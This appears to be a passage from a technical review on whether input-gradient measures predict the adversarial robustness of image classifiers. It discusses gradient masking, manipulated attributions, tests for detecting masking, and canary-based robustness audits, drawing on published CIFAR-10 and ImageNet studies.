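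First-order theory predicts roughly this, because the gradient at an image approximates the function less accurately farther from that image. But the networks had only standard training, so the larger attacks also left little accuracy by which to rank them. The result cannot show whether gradient size would rank adversarially trained networks by robustness at 8/255.

In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, covering every combination of three architectures, four training methods and several other settings. Most of the networks were trained adversarially. For each network, they averaged the $\ell_2$ norm of the loss gradient over the training images. Their main target was the robust generalization gap, which is how much accuracy under ten-step PGD drops from training images to test images.

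Networks with larger gradients had smaller gaps between robust accuracy on training and test images, with a $\tau$ of −0.42. Among networks with a similar loss under attack, the gradient norm predicted the gap better than any other measure tested. The relation also held for more than 100 networks from RobustBench. It probably arises because some networks had memorised their training images. A network that is nearly certain of an image's label has almost no loss gradient there, so a small average norm on training images can indicate overfitting. The result need not contradict the hypothesis that robust models have small gradients, because a small gap does not imply robustness. A standard network with no robust accuracy on either set of images has a gap of zero.

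The correlation with robust accuracy on test images had the expected sign but was weak ($\tau$ = −0.17), so choosing the network with the smaller gradient would pick the more robust one in about 58% of pairs. The correlation was much stronger when the compared networks differed only in the number of attack steps used in training (−0.74 on average), and almost absent when they differed only in whether training stopped early (−0.09). Kim and colleagues warn against concluding that one model is better than another because it has a better value on some measure.

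This study is the closest thing to a direct test of the gradient norm on robust networks, and its result is discouraging. However, it isn't quite the right test, because it included standard networks and took gradients from training images, where overfitting distorts them most. It also used the $\ell_2$ norm without dividing by the margin, although in theory $\ell_1$ is the right norm for these $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The attack was a short PGD run instead of AutoAttack.

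No published study appears to correlate the mean gradient norm on test images, or any statistic of integrated gradients, with AutoAttack accuracy across many independently trained networks. The computation required is too small to explain this gap. RobustBench already publishes networks with their AutoAttack results, so a study would only need to compute the gradients. One gradient for each of 1,000 images on 100 networks would take 200,000 passes, about as many as AutoAttack needed for 26 images on the most robust model that Scionis and colleagues measured. Integrated gradients with 50 points would take 10 million passes, equivalent to running AutoAttack for about 1,300 images with that model.

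## Cases built to make gradients mislead

The networks in the ranking studies came from people with no particular reason to tamper with the gradients, but other researchers have built networks to show how misleading gradients can be. In some of these networks, the input gradient is zero almost everywhere, yet the predictions are as fragile as before. In others, the designer chose in advance what the attributions would show.

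### How a gradient becomes uninformative

An overconfident output alone can cause gradient masking. With two classes and a margin of $m$, the probability of the correct class is $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. In 32-bit arithmetic, $p$ rounds to exactly 1 once $m$ exceeds about 17. A program that computes the loss gradient as $-(1-p)$ times the margin gradient then returns zero.

Gradients can also mislead by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) trained classifiers to tell filled-in ballot bubbles from empty ones. For an undefended ResNet-20, the loss gradient was exactly zero at the first PGD step for all 1,000 bubbles tested. The paper attributed this to the limited precision of floating-point numbers.

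Masking can also come from a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding the pixel values or compressing the image before classifying it. The output then changes only in jumps, and the gradient between jumps is zero. Defences that alter the image at random cause a related problem, because each gradient is computed from only one random draw. Training can also distort the loss surface close to the data, making the gradient there tiny or pointing it in a useless direction, while adversarial examples lie a little farther away.

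Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as able to withstand attackers with full access to the network, but without formal proof. Seven relied on uninformative gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0 and 9%, and broke the other partially. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on uninformative gradients, kept 47% accuracy.

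Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) is a technique for attacking networks that include a step with no useful derivative. The attacker runs the real step on the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth function on the backward pass. If the step changes the image only slightly, the replacement can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

### Goodfellow's staircase

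CLEVER divides the margin by an estimate of the steepest gradient near the image. Because it runs no attack, one might expect it to avoid the weaknesses of attacks. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that masking defeats it too. His example puts a staircase function in front of a fragile network $g$:

$$f(x) = g(h(x)), \qquad h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}$$

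With $c = 255$, the function $h$ rounds each pixel value up to the next level used in an ordinary digital image. The network's predictions and adversarial examples hardly change. But $h$ is constant on each step, so the gradient of $f$ is zero at almost every point. CLEVER samples only zero gradients, and its score rises to the maximum its settings allow.

CLEVER's theory covers only functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase function lacks, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps. If each ramp takes up a fraction $\delta$ of its step, the slope is $1/\delta$ on the ramps and zero elsewhere. As $\delta$ shrinks, the chance that any of a fixed number of samples lands on a ramp goes to zero.

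With the original settings, CLEVER computes 512,000 gradients per image and target class, each with 3,072 entries on CIFAR-10, or more than 1.5 billion entries in total. For every sample to miss the ramps, $\delta$ would have to be well below one in 1.5 billion, which makes the ramps narrower than the gaps between most 32-bit numbers. If the ramps were wider, a sample could land on one, where the slope is enormous, and the score would be far too low instead of too high. Goodfellow's argument is mathematically correct, but on a real computer the danger comes from true jumps and rounding.

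He also discusses rounding. Units with an S-shaped activation can saturate until the gradient through them rounds to zero. CLEVER does not indicate when this happens, so a user who gets a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

### What the reply answers

Weng and colleagues replied in the paper that also added curvature to CLEVER. They made three points:

- CLEVER uses logits, so saturation in the softmax (the function that turns logits into probabilities) does not affect it.
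- It samples many random points around the image, so it is likely to escape a small region of masked gradients.
- BPDA can handle steps without a useful derivative.

They tested only the last point, on a DenseNet-121 and 100 ImageNet images. One version reduced each colour channel from eight bits to three, and another compressed the image as a JPEG. With BPDA, these versions scored 19 to 28% lower than the unmodified network, so the masking did not raise their scores.

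This solves the staircase problem for evaluators who know about the staircase. Weng and colleagues say that CLEVER is meant for network designers, who do know. But Goodfellow had already granted that a user who knew about the problem might be able to remove it. His objection concerned users who don't know, and the reply gives them no way to find out. Using logits also does not remove saturation in the hidden layers. The point about random sampling is plausible, since nearly all of CLEVER's samples lie far from the image, but it remains untested. A proxy that takes one gradient at the image itself lacks any protection that random sampling may provide.

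### Adding a function to every logit

No masking is needed to make the gradient of a logit meaningless. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $s(x)$ to every logit $z_i$. The probabilities do not change, because the extra factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_i + s}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + s}} = \frac{e^{s}\,e^{z_i}}{e^{s}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

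Adding the same function $s$ to every logit changes the gradient of each logit to $\nabla z_i + \nabla s$, and $s$ can be any function of the input. For example, software often subtracts the largest logit from all of them to avoid overflow. The predicted class then has a logit of zero at every input, so the gradient of that logit is always zero. A proxy that rewards small or stable gradients of the predicted logit would give this network a perfect score, although its predictions and adversarial examples are unchanged. IG scores also change but need not vanish, because IG uses the same class's logit along the whole path, and another class may have the largest logit at the baseline.

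Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, similarly modified VGG19, a standard ImageNet network, by adding the same multiple of the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer to every logit. Attribution maps computed from the logits then highlighted the top left of the image, whatever it showed, while maps computed from the probabilities stayed the same. Further training would not undo the change, because the loss does not depend on the added term.

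The margin gradient is immune to this trick:

$$(z_y + s) - (z_j + s) = z_y - z_j$$
$$\nabla\big[(z_y + s) - (z_j + s)\big] = \nabla(z_y - z_j)$$

The loss gradient is also unaffected, since the loss depends only on the probabilities. But Srinivas and Fleuret also show that a tiny, rapid ripple can change the loss gradient greatly while hardly changing the loss. The same is true of the margin and its gradient. In the four-pixel model, adding $0.01\sin(1000\,x_1)$ changes the margin by at most 0.01, but the derivative for the first pixel, which was 4, now ranges from $-6$ to 14. Goodfellow's staircase works the same way. The difference between $h(x)$ and $x$ is a sawtooth no taller than 1/255, and its slope cancels the original slope.

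### Attributions made to order

Designers can also train a network to produce the attributions they want. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned VGG19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 with a loss that included the desired maps, which changed the attributions radically with little drop in accuracy. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023), a similar loss term pushed the gradients towards an arbitrary patch in the top left corner of the image. The term also ruined SmoothGrad's maps, so averaging over noisy copies of the image did not undo the manipulation.

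Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why this is possible. If real images lie on a $d$-dimensional surface in a $D$-dimensional space, the data determine the network's slope only along the surface and leave the slopes in the other $D - d$ directions free. They prove that for any classifier there is another with identical outputs on the whole surface whose gradient matches a chosen target, suitably scaled, with a mean squared error of at most $d/D$. The theorem does not cover IG, though they also study it.

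The theorem keeps the predictions on real images the same, but an attacker can leave the surface, so the new classifier may be more or less robust than the old one. An example from the paper illustrates this. A bank scores applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. It then adds taxes paid, which are always 0.4 times income, and includes the term

$$1000\,(0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes})$$

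This term is zero for every honest applicant, so the decisions stay the same. The weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and $-1000$ for taxes, which makes gender look irrelevant. The gradient is now misleading as an explanation of the decisions, but it is still a correct guide to adversarial robustness, because misstating taxes by 0.001 shifts the score by 1.

Manipulating a network's explanations does not necessarily make a fragile network look robust, but training the network on a proxy can. One ResNet-50 trained this way had attributions that followed image edges almost perfectly, while its accuracy under attack stayed below 3%.

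Misleading gradients matter most when the model's owner knows the test and benefits from a good score. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* suggests screening competition entries with its SGA score, which compares edges in the image with edges in the gradient. It argues that entrants control neither the test images nor the scoring, so they could raise their score only by changing how their network responds to images, which might also make the network more robust. Choosing the test images at random stops entrants from preparing for particular images, but they could still train their network to have edge-shaped gradients on images in general. Some steps of SGA have no useful derivative, though smooth replacements like those used in BPDA might make such training possible. The study reports no experiment in which someone tries to raise the score without improving robustness.

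### Does averaging along a path help?

IG is partly protected against local flatness. If a network is flat only near the data, its output must still change somewhere between the baseline and the image, and by completeness the IG scores add up to that change. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) gives this as a reason why IG mitigates saturation. The routine completeness check also detects the staircase, because every gradient along the path is zero and the computed IG scores therefore add up to zero instead of the difference in output between image and baseline.

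But IG examines a single line, and the nearest adversarial example usually lies in another direction. Consider a two-pixel model with the margin

$$f(x) = x_1 - 20\max(0,\; x_2 - x_1)$$

at the image $(0.8, 0.7)$. On the path from black, $x_2$ is always smaller than $x_1$, so the second term never becomes active. The gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the IG map is $(0.8, 0)$. Both suggest that an attacker would have to change the first pixel by 0.8. In fact, lowering the first pixel and raising the second by 0.07 each is enough to flip the prediction. *IG2* (2024) describes a similar function for which both methods give a relevant feature a score of zero.

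Nobody appears to have computed IG on networks that are known to mask their gradients, so the evidence is indirect. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, found that the parts of the path where the output hardly changes contribute disproportionately to the attribution. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) gives an example that may explain this, in which the output stopped changing after about 30% of the path but the gradients remained large, pointing across the path rather than along it. An attacker could exploit those gradients, so including them might even help a robustness proxy, but this is speculation.

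Averaging gradients along a path, as IG does, also stabilises attributions less than averaging them around the image. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, note that two neighbouring images on opposite sides of a ridge in the network's output can have very different gradients along their paths. When they attacked the attributions of normally trained networks, gradients averaged over random neighbours changed less than IG on most measures.

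### Detecting masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of gradient masking: one-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones, attacks without gradients succeed more often than attacks with them, or a larger perturbation budget does not help the attacker. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested quicker measures of masking on 25 CIFAR-10 networks. The two that worked best were the cosine similarity between the changes that FGSM and PGD make to an image, and the similarity between successive PGD perturbations. Both are low when the first gradient points in a direction that later steps have to correct.

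The table shows six of the networks. SPSA is an attack that estimates gradients from the outputs alone. The gradient norm is the average $\ell_2$ norm of the loss gradient on test images. All attacks have a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | SPSA | AutoAttack | Gradient norm | FGSM–PGD similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.068 | 0.06 |
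| Trained on PGD, 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 27.5 | 0.020 | 0.72 |
| Trained on FGSM, 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.742 | 0.07 |
| Trained with clipped weight gradients | 93.0 | 54.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 | 0.101 | 0.12 |
| Feature Scatter, a published defence | 87.0 | 71.5 | 67.0 | 39.0 | 0.021 | 0.48 |
| Most robust published defence tested | 88.0 | 68.0 | 70.0 | 61.5 | 0.009 | 0.75 |

The network trained on FGSM is more accurate on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones, but it has no robustness, as the gradient-free attack SPSA readily shows. However, SPSA greatly overestimates the robustness of the network with clipped gradients and of Feature Scatter, so passing one gradient-free attack does not rule out gradient masking. Low FGSM–PGD similarity does not prove masking either, because the standard network also has low similarity.

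The gradient norm correctly indicates that the network trained on FGSM is not robust. Its norm is 36 times that of the network trained on PGD, because its loss surface is steep and twisted near the data instead of flat. Gomes does not compare gradient norms with AutoAttack accuracy directly, but the published figures allow a small version of the test that the ranking studies lack. Across all 25 networks, leaving out pairs with equal AutoAttack accuracy and counting equal norms as half right, the network with the smaller norm is more robust in 90% of pairs. Ranking by FGSM accuracy is right in only 69%. Without the six networks that Gomes identifies as masking their gradients, the two proxies are about equal, at 89% and 90%.

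This is the best result so far for the plain gradient norm, and it comes from a case where FGSM, an equally quick attack, fails. But the test is easy, because the pool mixes undefended, weakly defended and strongly defended networks. Among the nine published defences that show no sign of masking, the gradient norm agrees with AutoAttack on 80% of pairs, the same as clean accuracy, while FGSM agrees on 84%. The accuracies seem to come from only 200 images, so some of the differences between these nine could be noise.

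Both a large gradient norm and a norm of zero can therefore be signs of masking. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, checks only for the large norm. It flags a network when at least two of three signals appear: an average loss-gradient norm above 0.1, a gap of more than 0.15 between attacks with and without gradients, and gradients that are very sensitive to noise. The ballot classifier, whose gradients are zero, would pass the norm check. If the pixel scales are comparable, four of Gomes's six masked networks would fail it, but so would two of the three undefended ones.

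*DRIFT* (2025) computes the slope of the loss in a random direction from the gradient, then measures the same slope by moving the image slightly both ways and comparing the losses. A mismatch shows that the computed gradient is wrong, as it would be for a staircase. The check can miss masking in which the loss really is flat or twisted near the image, because the two slopes can still agree.

### Canary audits

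Even an accurate attack on ordinary test images gives only an average. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, look for unusually weak spots by planting test cases, called canaries, in the training data. They first pick the training images with the lowest values of

$$m(x) - \epsilon\,\|\nabla m(x)\|_1$$

where $m$ is the margin over the runner-up class in a reference network. This is the first-order estimate of the margin after an $\ell_\infty$ attack. They change the label of each chosen image to the runner-up class and train the defended network on the altered data. For every canary whose false label the network has learned, they then run a 20-step PGD attack that tries to restore the original label.

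The table gives CIFAR-10 results for ordinary adversarial training and its variants MART and TRADES. Canaries make up 1% of the training images, and the perturbation budget is 8/255.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Ordinary attack succeeds | Canaries restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.3 | 36.8 | 91.1 |
| MART | 52.7 | 35.5 | 88.6 |
| TRADES | 49.8 | 38.7 | 64.3 |

The three networks get similar results in standard tests but differ widely in the canary audit. With adversarial training, half the budget was enough to restore 61% of the canaries. Jung and Szyller also audited two defences with formal guarantees. The guaranteed distance, within which the prediction provably cannot change, was five to seven times smaller for canaries than for ordinary images, but no attack succeeded within it.

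These percentages show how weakly a training method protects a few unusual examples, not how robust its correct predictions are. Some of that weakness comes from the canaries' false labels. The attack pushes the network back towards the true label, which is probably easier than causing an ordinary error.

Selecting canaries by the gradient score made the network more likely to learn their false labels, but it did not make the canaries easier to attack afterwards. With TRADES, the network learned 98% of the false labels when Jung and Szyller chose images by this score, and 23% when they chose them at random or by the margin alone. Attacking the restored canaries took an average change of 5.1/255 when they were chosen by the gradient score, 4.5/255 when chosen by margin and 4.0/255 when chosen at random.

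A canary audit cannot replace a quick proxy because the auditor has to alter the training data and retrain the network. It is not a test for gradient masking either, because it uses a PGD attack to restore the labels, and masked gradients could make that attack fail too.
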